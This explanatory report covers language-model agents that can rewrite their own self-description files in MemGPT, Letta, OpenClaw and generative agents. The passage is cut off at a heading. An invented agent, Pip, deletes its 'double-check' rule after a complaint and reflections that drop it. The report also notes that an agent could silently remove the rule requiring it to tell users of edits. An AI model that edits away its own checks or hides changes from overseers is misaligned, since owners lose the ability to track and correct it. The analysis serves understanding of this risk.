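# AI agents that edit their own persona and self-description

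## Language-model agents and where their character is stored

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, giving it tools, a memory and a task. Some of these agents keep a written statement of who they are and what they value, which they can edit. Suppose one agent's statement contains the line "I double-check before acting". After a week of complaints about slow work, the agent replaces it with "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards", and the model reads the new line on its next turn.

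The edit changed a few words in a file but not the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. The agent may now be more reckless, or it may only have begun to describe itself that way, and you can't tell which by reading the file. The file can matter because a language model carries so little from one moment to the next.

### What a model keeps between calls

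By default, a language model keeps nothing between requests. A program sends it text and it returns text, but the exchange doesn't change its weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. A chatbot that seems to remember how a conversation began is rereading the beginning. The history needn't be genuine, since developers can write the model's "earlier replies" themselves and have it continue from those. Anthropic also offers a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the feature changes only where the text is stored.

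A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory, in contrast to the much larger body of text used in training. The window has a limited size, so a person or program has to choose what goes in. The system prompt usually comes first. It contains standing instructions that apply from the first turn, such as a role, a tone and a set of rules. It is followed by the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and any notes the software has added.

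A model only produces output, and other software turns that output into action. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a tool for deleting files and the path of the file to delete. Ordinary code then carries out the request. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The code adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer. An agent is this loop, repeated until the model stops making tool calls. During an hour-long job, the software may call the model hundreds of times, each time with a longer text.

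The software around the model goes by two names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that combines them with the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses "harness" for the software that builds the context, executes actions and keeps state, and it counts the model and the harness together as the agent. Some writers use "scaffold" for whatever the software assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the program that then runs it. This report uses "scaffold" for both, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents while the agent works (*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, 2026).

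Scaffolds compensate for this forgetting with persistent memory, which is text stored outside the model, on a disk or in a database, that can return to the context window in a later session. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, describes a tool that lets the model create, read, update and delete files that last from one session to the next. Scaffolds differ in how they return stored text to the context window. They load some of it in every session and some only when the agent makes a tool call to fetch it. Text that is always loaded can affect everything the agent does, whereas archived text affects only the sessions in which the agent looks it up.

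The Bau Lab at Northeastern University runs several agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an agent to messaging apps. The lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* gives their working rule as "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Some of these agents run on Claude and others on Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company, but they use the same kinds of file. In principle, one could replace either an agent's model or its files and keep the other. The agent's name, history and declared values would go with the files, while some of its habits would go with the model, and it is not obvious in advance which ones.

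### Three places to look for character

An agent's character is easiest to find in its self-description, which is stored text, in or about the agent's own voice, that covers who it is, what it values and how it behaves. Anyone with access can read this text, compare it with an earlier version and restore the old wording.

Conduct is what the agent says and does, including the files it deletes, the messages it sends, and the questions it asks or fails to ask. An observer has to study it through logs and tests, over enough tasks to distinguish habits from one-off actions.

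Trained character is the set of dispositions that training put into the weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on chosen examples, and often on human judgements, where people rank sample answers and the training pushes the model towards answers like the higher-ranked ones. This process can produce a tendency to ask before doing something irreversible. Such a tendency is present in every call, whatever the self-description contains.

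An agent's self-description, its actions and the behavior of its underlying model can disagree. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers might have "I double-check before acting" in its self-description. An employee asks it to clear out the old backups, and it deletes everything older than thirty days, including the only copy of last year's accounts. When an engineer later gives the same request to the same model without the scaffold, the model asks which backups count as old and whether other copies exist.

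A cautious model with a cautious self-description could still produce a rash agent, because the context window held more than the self-description. OpenClaw's standard prompt, as documented in *System prompt*, has an "Execution Bias" section that tells the model to act on actionable requests in the same turn and to continue until the work is done or blocked, though it also tells the model to verify before finalizing. A memory file might add that this employee hates being asked questions. An agent with a delete tool can also carry out a deletion that a bare model could only describe. Any of these could outweigh one line about double-checking.

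The engineer's test also has a weakness. It assumes that a model's answers reveal how an agent built on that model will behave, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls "scaffold-generalization". The assumption holds only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. In the backup case, at least the first three differed. The agent read a longer text than the bare model did, produced a command rather than a sentence, and saw the result of each step before taking the next. The paper calls the assumption strong and unsubstantiated, though it acknowledges that the question is still open. The bare model's question is therefore some evidence of a cautious disposition, but weak evidence of what the agent will do on a live server.

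A model produces nothing without input, so its trained character can't be observed apart from context and must be inferred from behaviour under varied conditions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes five layers in which a persistent agent can change: pretraining, later training, self-narrative, memory, and changes to the weights during use. In this scheme, the self-narrative layer, which includes self-description files, can be read directly, while the effects of training show only indirectly. Tallam also distinguishes editing a self-description, which changes the instruction, from changing the weights, which changes what interprets the instruction. The same file can therefore lead to different behaviour under a different model.

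All five layers together produce an agent's conduct, so conduct is not itself a layer. An agent's character is stored in text and in weights and shows in its conduct, and it is risky to infer one of these from another. In *MICROVERSE*, a simulated world in which agents may revise their own profiles, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn that a changed profile does not by itself show that the model has acquired a lasting value, or that its actions have changed to match. This warning applies well beyond their simulation.

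### When a self-description is writable

Many agents have some text about themselves in the context window. This text is a writable self-description if the agent can change it and the model reads it again later.

A little notation brings out what the conditions do together. Let *w* be the model's weights, *s* the self-description, and *x* everything else in the context window during a session. Leaving chance aside, conduct depends on all three:

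conduct = F(*w*, *s*, *x*)

Rewriting the file is a tool call, which makes it a piece of conduct too. The next version of the text, *s′*, therefore depends on the same things:

*s′* = G(*w*, *s*, *x*)

An agent's current self-description influences the next one it writes. An agent that has just read that it is bold may or may not be more likely to describe itself as even bolder. The equations allow both possibilities, and they also allow *w* to be so strong that *s* hardly matters.

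A fixed system prompt fails the second condition. A prompt such as "You are a careful assistant" is about the agent, and the model reads it at every call, but only the developer can change it, so *s′* always equals *s*. The prompt may greatly affect the agent's behavior, but the agent can't use it to record its conclusions about itself. Letta, a framework for agents with memory, lets developers apply the same restriction to part of an agent's memory by marking a block of text as read-only.

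A stored fact about the user, such as "Maria is a vegetarian," fails the first condition because it doesn't describe the agent, even if the agent wrote it and reads it back for months. Letta separates the two kinds of text by label, with a "human" block for the user and a "persona" block for the agent's self-concept. However, the content matters more than the label. "Maria likes it when I skip the checks" could easily end up among the facts about Maria, but in practice it would work as a statement of how the agent behaves, and anyone who inspects only the persona block would miss it.

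The third condition rules out a diary that nobody rereads. Suppose an agent writes every evening that it was too hesitant and will be bolder tomorrow. The entry may influence the rest of that session, because the tool call that wrote it is still in the context window. But if nothing loads the diary afterwards, tomorrow's session starts without it, and *s* drops out of the first equation. Real diaries are often reread only some of the time. OpenClaw leaves an agent's daily notes out of the context window on ordinary turns, but the agent can search them, and the software can load recent ones when a user starts a new session or resets the old one. A note about the agent in such a diary meets the third condition whenever it returns to the context window.

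An agent with a tool that can write to its identity file can change the file even if the text forbids it. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has an identity file called SOUL.md, in a format modelled on OpenClaw's. Its instructions for the agent's files in general are "Read them. Update them.", but its last line is "Don't modify this file. Read only." OpenClaw's template for its own SOUL.md ends with "This file is yours to evolve." If the agent has write access, a written ban keeps the text fixed only as long as the agent obeys it. OpenClaw's documentation likewise acknowledges that the safety rules in its system prompt guide the model without enforcing anything.

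It seems best to read the second condition as being about what the agent is able to do, and to treat what it is permitted to do as a separate fact. A list of intended authors is therefore not enough to decide a case. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, names the user as the person who writes SOUL.md, which the agent sees at the start of each session. This self-description is fixed, provided that the agent's tools cannot edit the file.

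Several systems meet all three conditions, including MemGPT and its successor Letta, OpenClaw with its standard template, and some descendants of the "generative agents", simulated characters that draw conclusions about themselves from their memories. The rest of the evidence has to show what happens to the character and priorities of such an agent. It might gradually edit itself into a different character, or it might fill its file with new resolutions and go on behaving as its training disposed it to. There are reasons to expect either outcome. Tallam argues that people can declare themselves changed without changing, but that this may not be true of agents, because an edit to a file that every session loads can alter behaviour at once. Yet Tallam also holds that, for now, training often prevails over shallow edits. The weights stay the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from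 tracking the file's text and the agent's behaviour separately over time.

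## Self-descriptions that an agent can edit: MemGPT, Letta and OpenClaw

Editable self-descriptions came out of an attempt to work around the limit on how much text a model can read at once. The first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could read about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) puts that at roughly 140 chat messages. A companion chatbot can get through that many in a few days, after which the beginning of the conversation no longer fits in the context window. *MemGPT* let the model choose what to keep in the window, which could include a description of the character it was playing.

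### MemGPT: a model that manages its own memory

MemGPT borrows the idea of virtual memory from operating systems. An operating system keeps the data in current use in a computer's small, fast memory, moves the rest to a much larger disk and fetches it back when needed, so that a program can run as if fast memory were far larger than it is. In MemGPT, the context window takes the place of fast memory, and two databases take the place of the disk. The model moves much of the data itself through tool calls, which the paper calls function calls, whereas an ordinary program leaves this to the operating system.

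The context window has three parts. The system instructions come first. They explain the memory system, and the model can't change them. The "working context" comes next and is a fixed-size block of free text that only function calls can alter. In a chat, it holds important facts about the user and the persona the agent has adopted. The rest of the window is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, "recall storage" keeps every past message, and "archival storage" keeps documents and notes of any length. The model can read text from these two databases only after fetching it into the window.

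An agent's self-description is part of the working context, so the model reads it at every call. Letta traces its "human" and "persona" blocks to the original chat agent, which kept both in that context and gave each a character limit so that neither could fill the context window. The model could edit the blocks with two functions: core_memory_append added text to the end of a block, and core_memory_replace exchanged one passage for another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists core_memory_append among MemGPT's memory functions. Letta's *Base tools* documentation page still lists both functions, but as deprecated in favour of newer tools.

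If the model tries to add text beyond the size limit, the function fails, and MemGPT returns the error to the model so that it can try something else. To record a new trait in a full persona block, the agent therefore has to choose an old one to cut or compress.

MemGPT's software also influences when the agent writes to its memory. Once the prompt passes a threshold, for example 70% of the context window, the software inserts a warning that older messages will soon drop out, and the model can save what it wants to keep. At a second threshold, the software removes a batch of messages and combines them with the old summary into a new one. Some edits will therefore happen when space runs short, whether or not the agent has learned anything about itself. The model can also request another turn immediately after a function call, and MemGPT can run it on a timer with no user present. An agent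 could therefore search its history and revise its persona several times before anyone sees a reply.

In Letta's example of a persona block, an agent that says it prefers vanilla ice cream can write that down and give the same answer the next time someone asks. The first answer may have been mostly chance, since a model picks its words partly at random and might have said chocolate on another run. Once the preference is in the block, the model reads it at every call and will probably repeat it. More important preferences can be recorded in the same way. An agent that happened to skip a confirmation once, without any harm, could write in the block that it doesn't need to ask, and this would become a lasting part of its self-description.

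### What the MemGPT experiments measured

Packer and colleagues tested the design on chat and on long documents. For chat they used a dataset of conversations in which people talked over five sessions, each playing one consistent persona. A language model wrote questions that only someone who had taken part in the earlier sessions could answer, and a model also judged the replies. GPT-4 alone got 32.1% right, and GPT-4 with MemGPT got 92.5%. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 35.3% and 93.4%, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo 38.7% and 66.9%. Some of the gain must come from the fact that MemGPT could search the full record of the old sessions, while the plain models saw only a compressed summary.

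In a second chat test, the agent had to open a new conversation by drawing on earlier ones. The researchers scored each opener by its similarity to the persona statements in the dataset. MemGPT with GPT-4 reached 0.868 on one such score, compared with 0.800 for human-written openers. MemGPT's openers tended to be longer and cover more of the persona, which probably raises similarity scores. Packer and colleagues judged that storing information in the working context was key to engaging openers. This is the closest their experiments come to showing that text in the working context changes what an agent says.

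The document tests measured retrieval. In one, the model had to follow a chain of lookups among 140 pairs of identifiers, where the value stored under one identifier could be the next one to look up. Plain GPT-4 scored zero once the chain had three levels of nesting, while MemGPT with GPT-4 was as accurate on long chains as on short ones.

None of these experiments tracked the persona text over time or tested whether conduct changed with it. In their abstract, the researchers describe agents that "remember, reflect, and evolve dynamically", but they measured only the remembering. If anything, they were trying to prevent change, since they wanted the agent's new statements to agree with its old ones and, for the recall test, instructed it to immerse itself in its assigned role and never say that it was an AI. A recall score also can't distinguish a stable character from a changing one, because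 an agent that had rewritten itself from careful to reckless over five sessions could still correctly remember coming home from Hawaii with a shell necklace.

### Letta: labelled blocks and the tools that edit them

Letta turned MemGPT's two blocks into a general-purpose component. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a length limit. The developer supplies the first version of the text, and one of Letta's sample persona blocks starts as "My name is Sam, the all-knowing sentient AI." The sample persona blocks are limited to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words of English, but the developer can change this limit.

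Letta stores the blocks in a database and rebuilds the prompt each time it calls the model, using the current value of every block attached to the agent. An edit to the persona block therefore takes effect at the next model call, which may come seconds later in the middle of the same task. The prompt lists each block's label, description, character count and character limit, followed by its text.

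According to Letta, an agent relies mainly on a block's description to decide how to read and write the block. The default description for a persona block begins "Stores details about your current persona, guiding how you behave and respond", and goes on to mention consistency and personality, but a developer can replace it. An agent would presumably make fewer changes to a block described as "your fixed character, to be corrected only for errors" than to one described as "your evolving sense of who you are", even if the text and tools were identical. Letta's standard editing tools change only the block's value, which holds the self-description itself, so the agent cannot use them to change the block's description.

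The three main editing tools differ in how much they can remove. With memory_insert, the agent adds text at a chosen line. This can't delete anything, but the new text can contradict an earlier line, and the model then has to reconcile the two on every later call. With memory_replace, the agent supplies the passage to remove and the text to put in its place. The passage must match the existing text exactly, including spaces, and the call fails if it occurs more than once. Having to reproduce the passage makes accidental deletion less likely, though in principle the agent could copy out the entire block and replace it.

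With memory_rethink, the agent writes a complete new text, and anything it doesn't include is lost. Letta recommends this tool for condensing a cluttered block, reorganising it or merging several pieces of information, and the other two for small changes. The agent chooses which tool to use each time. If a line is missing after a rethink, the new text looks the same whether the model judged the line out of date or just left it out while tidying.

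### One edit, step by step

Consider an invented agent called Pip, which sends emails for a small theatre. Pip runs on Letta, and its persona block contains three lines:

> My name is Pip and I run the theatre's mailing list. I double-check before acting, because in March I sent a draft to 400 people. I keep my messages short.

One Tuesday the theatre's manager, Ruth, asks Pip to send a reminder about Friday's show. Pip asks her which list to use, whether to mention the matinee and whether she wants to see a draft. Ruth says she is tired of questions and tells Pip to just send it.

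Pip sends the email and then calls memory_replace. It gives "persona" as the label, the whole second line as the text to remove, and "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards." as the replacement. Letta finds the exact match, swaps the lines and saves the new value in its database. At the next model call the prompt has the same system instructions and the same description of what a persona block is for. The character count has gone from 155 to 118, out of 5,000, and the text below it now runs:

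> My name is Pip and I run the theatre's mailing list. I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards. I keep my messages short.

The recent messages follow the blocks and include Ruth's complaint and the tool call. The old line is still in the model's context because the tool call quotes it. Once those messages leave the window, Pip's context will contain only the new version.

The edit removed both the habit of checking and the block's only record that Pip once sent a draft to 400 people. Neither Pip nor a new employee reading the block would now learn why anyone had wanted the checks. The new line is also much broader than the complaint that prompted it, since Ruth objected to one routine reminder and "I act fast" covers everything Pip does. It is poor advice for this job, because nobody can fix an email that 400 people have already received.

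Pip could instead have used memory_insert to add "For routine reminders, I send without asking" and kept the old line with its reason. If it had used memory_rethink, it might have condensed the block to "I'm Pip, a quick and concise assistant for the theatre", which would have removed the warning about March without Pip having to quote it.

The old wording may survive outside the block. Letta keeps messages, reasoning and tool calls in a database even after they leave the context window, according to Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents*. A memory_replace call includes both the old passage and the new one, so an engineer who finds the call can undo the edit. A memory_rethink call includes only the new text, so the engineer would have to recover the old text from its original source, which might be another tool call or the developer's initial setup. Developers can also overwrite a block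 directly through Letta's programming interface. The agent's tool calls wouldn't include these changes, so a history reconstructed from them could have gaps.

Pip could in principle also find the old line by searching its past conversations, but nothing in the new block would lead it to search. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that doesn't know a critical fact exists somewhere in its archive. The term fits well when the fact is a deleted line about the agent itself.

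Letta's newer products deal with part of this problem. Letta now recommends its Agent SDK to new developers. The SDK's memory system, MemFS, tracks memory with git, a program that saves successive snapshots of files and compares them. The older V1 SDK has only memory blocks, without that history.

### Blocks with more than one writer

By default, a Letta agent can edit its persona block. A developer who wants to fix part of the agent's character can put the lines that mustn't change in a read-only block and leave the rest in the persona block. Letta's sample read-only block holds company policies, such as protecting customer data. The read-only setting protects only the block's wording. An agent could still write "I don't let policies slow me down" in its persona block. The model would then receive both texts at every call, and the read-only setting wouldn't determine which one it followed.

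Several agents can also share a block. When one of them edits it, the new text appears in the others' context windows. In Letta's example, two agents have separate persona blocks and share one about their organisation. This seems sensible, because if ten agents shared a persona block, Ruth's remark to one of them could make all ten hasty. Sharing can also cause edits to be lost. A direct update replaces the whole value of a block, so if two processes write at about the same time, the later write erases the earlier one. Letta warns developers about this and suggests making a block read-only if agents shouldn't modify it.

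One use of sharing is the "sleep-time" agent, which works while the main agent is idle. It might review past conversations or a codebase, draw conclusions and write them to a block that the main agent reads. Letta calls the result "learned context". The company's examples are about knowledge and tasks, but a persona block is technically like any other block, so a developer could have a sleep-time agent refine it too.

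In that arrangement, another agent would write the text about the main agent. This background agent would have different instructions and possibly a different model. In the notation used above, the next self-description *s′* would depend on the background agent's weights and context rather than the main agent's. The tool call that changed the self-description would also be in the background agent's history, not the main agent's. After Pip edited its own self-description, Ruth's complaint stayed in its context for a while, but an agent whose self-description was edited overnight might have no sign that anything had changed.

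The arrangement still has points in its favor. A background agent isn't in the middle of an argument with an impatient manager. It could weigh a month of conversations instead of the last message, and a developer could instruct it to keep the reasons behind old lines. The design makes it possible to test whether that leads to better revisions.

### OpenClaw: an identity kept in ordinary files

OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity in text files, in a folder called the workspace, rather than in a persona block. The agent has no special tool for editing these files, but it can change them with the same tools it uses to read, write and edit any other file, unless the owner restricts those tools. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* divides the material as follows.

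| File | What it holds | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, rules and priorities | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, "vibe" and emoji | With the other identity files |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions only |

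OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about when an edit to SOUL.md takes effect. According to the description of the system prompt, OpenClaw adds the identity files to the context window on every turn, so an agent that rewrites SOUL.md reads the new version on its next turn. According to the description of the agent runtime, OpenClaw adds the files on the first turn of a new session, so the agent may keep working under the old version until the session ends, with the new wording visible only in the tool call that wrote it. In both cases, the next session starts with the new text.

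By default, OpenClaw puts at most 20,000 characters of any one file into the prompt, and 60,000 characters in total. An earlier version of the documentation gave 12,000 per file, and owners can set their own limits. If a file is too long, the software cuts the copy that goes into the prompt and marks the cut, but leaves the file on disk intact. A MemGPT agent with a full persona block has to decide what to drop, whereas an OpenClaw agent can keep writing past the limit. The self-description on disk can therefore differ from the one the model reads, and a change between two versions of a very long SOUL.md may be in a passage that never reached the model.

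The two can differ in other ways. OpenClaw lets an owner install a small program, called a hook, that replaces SOUL.md with an alternate persona when the software builds the prompt, without changing the file. And when an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets the operating instructions and notes on tools but not SOUL.md, according to the documentation of the system prompt, which describes an older arrangement of the files. If this is still the case, an agent can describe itself as careful and then hand a deletion to a sub-agent that carries it out without receiving that description.

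#### The first conversation

An OpenClaw agent usually writes part of its self-description on the first day. A new workspace contains BOOTSTRAP.md, a file with instructions for a short "birth sequence". In OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the agent asks the user what to call it and must not suggest a name. It then proposes one line about its manner, which the user can veto or adjust once, and picks an emoji. If it can generate images, it offers the user a choice of four portraits. It saves the results in IDENTITY.md, copies the line about its manner into SOUL.md and deletes the instructions.

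OpenClaw's *IDENTITY template* gives the agent more freedom. It has blanks for a name, a kind of creature, a vibe, an emoji and an avatar, and the note next to the name reads "pick something you like". An agent that reads both templates has to work out who chooses its name.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping*, a workspace normally counts as configured once SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md differs from its starting template, or once a memory folder exists. The first edit to an agent's self-description is therefore usually enough for OpenClaw to treat the agent as ready.

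#### The default SOUL.md

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens by telling the agent, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to have opinions, to look for an answer before asking, to fully complete what people ask of it, and to remember that it is a guest in someone's life. A section on boundaries covers private information and group chats. Near the end, the template instructs the agent, "If you change this file, tell the user", explaining that the file is the agent's soul and the user should know. The last line makes the file the agent's own to evolve: "As you learn who you are, update it."

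The template's only safeguard on edits is the instruction to tell the user about them, and that instruction is in the file that the agent may edit. An agent condensing its SOUL.md could remove the instruction in the same edit that it was supposed to report. This could happen without any intent to hide changes, since the agent could easily mistake a line about notifying the user for clutter in a file about personality.

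OpenClaw's developers have revised the template too. An earlier version told the agent to be careful with external actions such as emails and bold with internal ones such as reading and organising, and added, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The current version drops that line and tells the agent to check before public or outbound actions "nobody asked for". An agent unsure about an email the user had requested was supposed to ask first under the old wording, but seems free to send it under the new one. OpenClaw's setup command doesn't overwrite existing files, so an agent installed with the old template may still have the stricter wording while a newer agent on the same model has the looser one.

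OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends a narrower use of the file, limited to what changes how the agent feels to talk to, such as its tone, opinions, humour, bluntness and boundaries. Operating rules belong in AGENTS.md. The guide advises against turning SOUL.md into a life story, a changelog or a dump of security policy. Most of the default template fits this advice. But the template also includes rules for when to look things up instead of asking, how fully to carry out a request and when to check before sending something. These rules govern what the agent does, yet they are in a file that the template invites the agent to rewrite. The Bau Lab likewise describes its own agents' SOUL.md as containing values as well as personality and communication style.

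A drawback of the advice against changelogs is that it discourages the agent from recording in SOUL.md how the text came about. Pip's line about the draft in March was a small piece of life story, and it was the most useful thing in the block. The guide recommends keeping instructions "versioned for stable personality", which would keep the history outside SOUL.md. The goal of a stable personality is harder to reconcile with the template's statement that the agent is becoming someone.

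The guide also offers the "Molty prompt", a message that users can paste to their agent to have it rewrite SOUL.md. The message asks for strong opinions, mandatory brevity, permission to swear and the deletion of every rule that sounds corporate, meaning any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces" could appear in almost any employee handbook. A sensible model would probably keep that rule, since the guide elsewhere lists boundaries among the things that belong in the file, but the message makes no exception for boundaries, so the agent has to decide. Because the agent rewrites the whole file, a user who asks for a change of tone can also get an unintended change in the agent's priorities.

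#### What happens to earlier versions

If git is installed, OpenClaw automatically sets it up in a new workspace. But git saves a version only when someone makes a "commit", and OpenClaw leaves the timing to the owner's instructions and habits. If an agent revised SOUL.md five times between two commits, the history would show only one change. The suggested message for routine commits is "Update memory", which wouldn't help anyone find when an agent stopped asking permission before sending emails. OpenClaw also stores session transcripts in a database outside the workspace, which may help fill gaps in the history.

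### How the designs differ

MemGPT, Letta and OpenClaw all return the agent's own text to its model, but they make different kinds of change easy.

| | MemGPT | Letta memory blocks | OpenClaw SOUL.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The agent, through function calls | The agent, the developer and any agent that shares the block | The agent, the user and any program with access to the file |
| Largest single revision | Whatever fits in a fixed-size block | The whole block, up to its limit | The whole file |
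| Earlier versions | In stored messages only | In stored tool calls, with gaps; MemFS adds git tracking | In git, if someone commits them |
| When the model rereads it | Every model call | Every model call | Every session, and possibly every turn |

The designs differ most in how firmly an owner can deny the agent write access. In Letta, an owner can make individual blocks read-only. In OpenClaw, an owner can restrict the agent's tools or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the workspace from which its edits don't reach the real files. Either measure protects SOUL.md but also stops the agent from updating the notes it needs for its work. An owner who finds this too inconvenient can only ask the agent in writing not to edit the file.

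A short persona block forces an agent to choose often what to keep, and each time it can lose a reason or a qualification, so its character may end up simplified. A 20,000-character file seldom forces such choices, so old lines can pile up beside newer ones that contradict them. The file may then describe several characters at once, leaving the model to settle between them on each turn. I expect simplification to be easier to notice, because a reader can take in a 5,000-character block in one sitting.

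Researchers can only partly reconstruct the history of such an agent from stored tool calls and occasional commits, neither of which was made for this purpose. By default, none of these systems records what the model read at each turn alongside what the agent then did. A researcher who wants that record has to start saving it before the agent's first edit.

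## Self-descriptions inferred from memories: generative agents

A self-description can also change without anyone editing it. In the simulated town of *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the software regularly has a language model describe each character from that character's memories, so the description changes as memories accumulate. The characters have no persona block or identity file to rewrite.

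The town, Smallville, looks like the video game The Sims and has a café, a pharmacy and a college. Its twenty-five residents run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wanted to create believable characters for games and social simulations. They ran the town for two days of game time.

### The memory stream and how the software searches it

Each character starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software splits this paragraph at its semicolons and saves each part as a separate memory.

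These memories are the first entries in the "memory stream", a list of everything the character has perceived, planned or concluded. Each entry has a description in ordinary language, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. Most entries are observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty".

A full stream doesn't fit in the context window, and summarising all of it works badly. When the researchers tried this with Isabella, who works at the café, and asked what she was passionate about, she talked blandly about collaboration and cleanliness. So the software scores every memory against a query, such as a question or the current situation, and gives the model the best matches:

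score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. An unused memory keeps about 89% of its recency after one game day and half after almost six. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the software creates the memory. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. To score relevance, the software converts the memory and the query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction.

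The software then rescales each of the three components so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1, so the score is the sum of the rescaled components and falls between 0 and 3. Rescaling can magnify small differences. Over two days, raw recency can fall only from 1 to about 0.79, but the memory that has gone unused longest still gets a rescaled recency of 0.

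Recency depends on when the software last used a memory, not on when the event happened. A line from the seed paragraph can therefore stay recent indefinitely if the software keeps using it, but the longer it goes unused, the less likely it is to be used again.

### Reflection

Generative agents judge people poorly from observations alone. When the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, whom he met most often but only in passing. To choose Maria, he first needed to conclude that they both cared about research.

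Reflection produces such conclusions. It starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. Nineteen events as important as asking out a crush, or seventy-six as minor as cleaning a room, would exceed that threshold.

The software first gives the model the character's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that those memories could answer. For Klaus, one question was what topic he is passionate about. The software then uses each question as a query and retrieves the highest-scoring memories. The model reads these as a numbered list and writes five insights, citing the entries that support each one. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software saves this insight in the memory stream as a new memory, with pointers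 to the four entries.

Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so over time they form a tree. Observations such as "Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification" are at the bottom, with increasingly abstract statements above them. In the researchers' example, the top of the tree is Klaus's view of himself as highly dedicated to research.

### The text that describes the character

The seed paragraph describes the character, but the model receives parts of it only when the software retrieves them. The software gives the model a separate summary of the character for planning a day, reacting to an event or writing dialogue. To produce this summary, the software searches the memory stream separately for the character's core characteristics, current occupation, and feelings about recent progress in life, and the model summarises the results of each search. The software then adds the character's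 name, age and traits at the start and reuses the whole text until the next regular update.

This summary does the work of a persona block. In the notation used above, the model computes the self-description *s* from the part of the memory stream *M* that the search R returns:

*s* = D(*w*, R(*M*))

The character has no tool for editing *s*, but whatever it does, hears or concludes adds to *M* and can change the next summary. Park and colleagues wrote that a character's summary and behaviour "will evolve" as records accumulate. The summary also depends on the weights *w*, since another model could describe the same memories differently.

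Only an agent's name, age and traits are fixed. Eddy Lin's traits, for example, are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". If he had several bad experiences with visitors, his summary could list him as hospitable and then describe him as wary of strangers.

Developers who adopt the design can keep more of the character fixed than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, describes generative agents whose traits and lifestyle are stored in a short "scratch" file that the software includes in every prompt. In that version, the description never changes, so it can limit how much new memories alter the character.

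### Pip without a persona block

Suppose Pip, the theatre's email agent, had a memory stream instead of a persona block. On Tuesday it sends Ruth's reminder, and soon after it starts a reflection with the question "How does Pip approach its work?" To keep the sums short, assume the stream holds three memories and only two fit in the prompt. The importance and relevance values are invented.

| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
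|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pip double-checks before acting, because in March it sent a draft to 400 people | 72 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1.00 |
| 2. Ruth told Pip to stop asking questions and just send the email | 2 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.98 + 1 + 0 | 1.98 |
| 3. Pip sent the reminder without showing Ruth a draft, and nothing went wrong | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 1 + 0.33 + 0.20 | 1.53 |

Memory 1 is the most relevant to the question, but it ranks last because Pip hasn't used it since Saturday and the model rated it the least important. The model therefore receives only memories 2 and 3 and generates the conclusion "Pip works fast and doesn't need to check first (because of 2, 3)."

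An hour later, the software updates Pip's summary. The new reflection reads like a description of character, so it closely matches the query "Pip's core characteristics". Its relevance is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for memory 1 and 0.50 for memory 2. It is also recent and has an importance of 6, which brings its score to 2.57. Memory 1 scores 1.00 again, too low to be retrieved. The next summary describes Pip as a fast worker who sends emails without checking.

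The old persona line is still in the memory stream, unedited, along with the reason for it, but it isn't in the model's context when the model chooses how to handle the next email.

The result depends heavily on when the software last used each memory. If it had also used memory 1 an hour before the reflection, memory 1 would have scored 2.00 and Ruth's complaint 1.00. The model's input for describing what kind of worker Pip is would then have included the memory about the 400 people. Rescaling exaggerates such effects when there are only three memories, but recent use also affects a memory's chance of being retrieved from a long stream.

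### How people rated the characters in 2023

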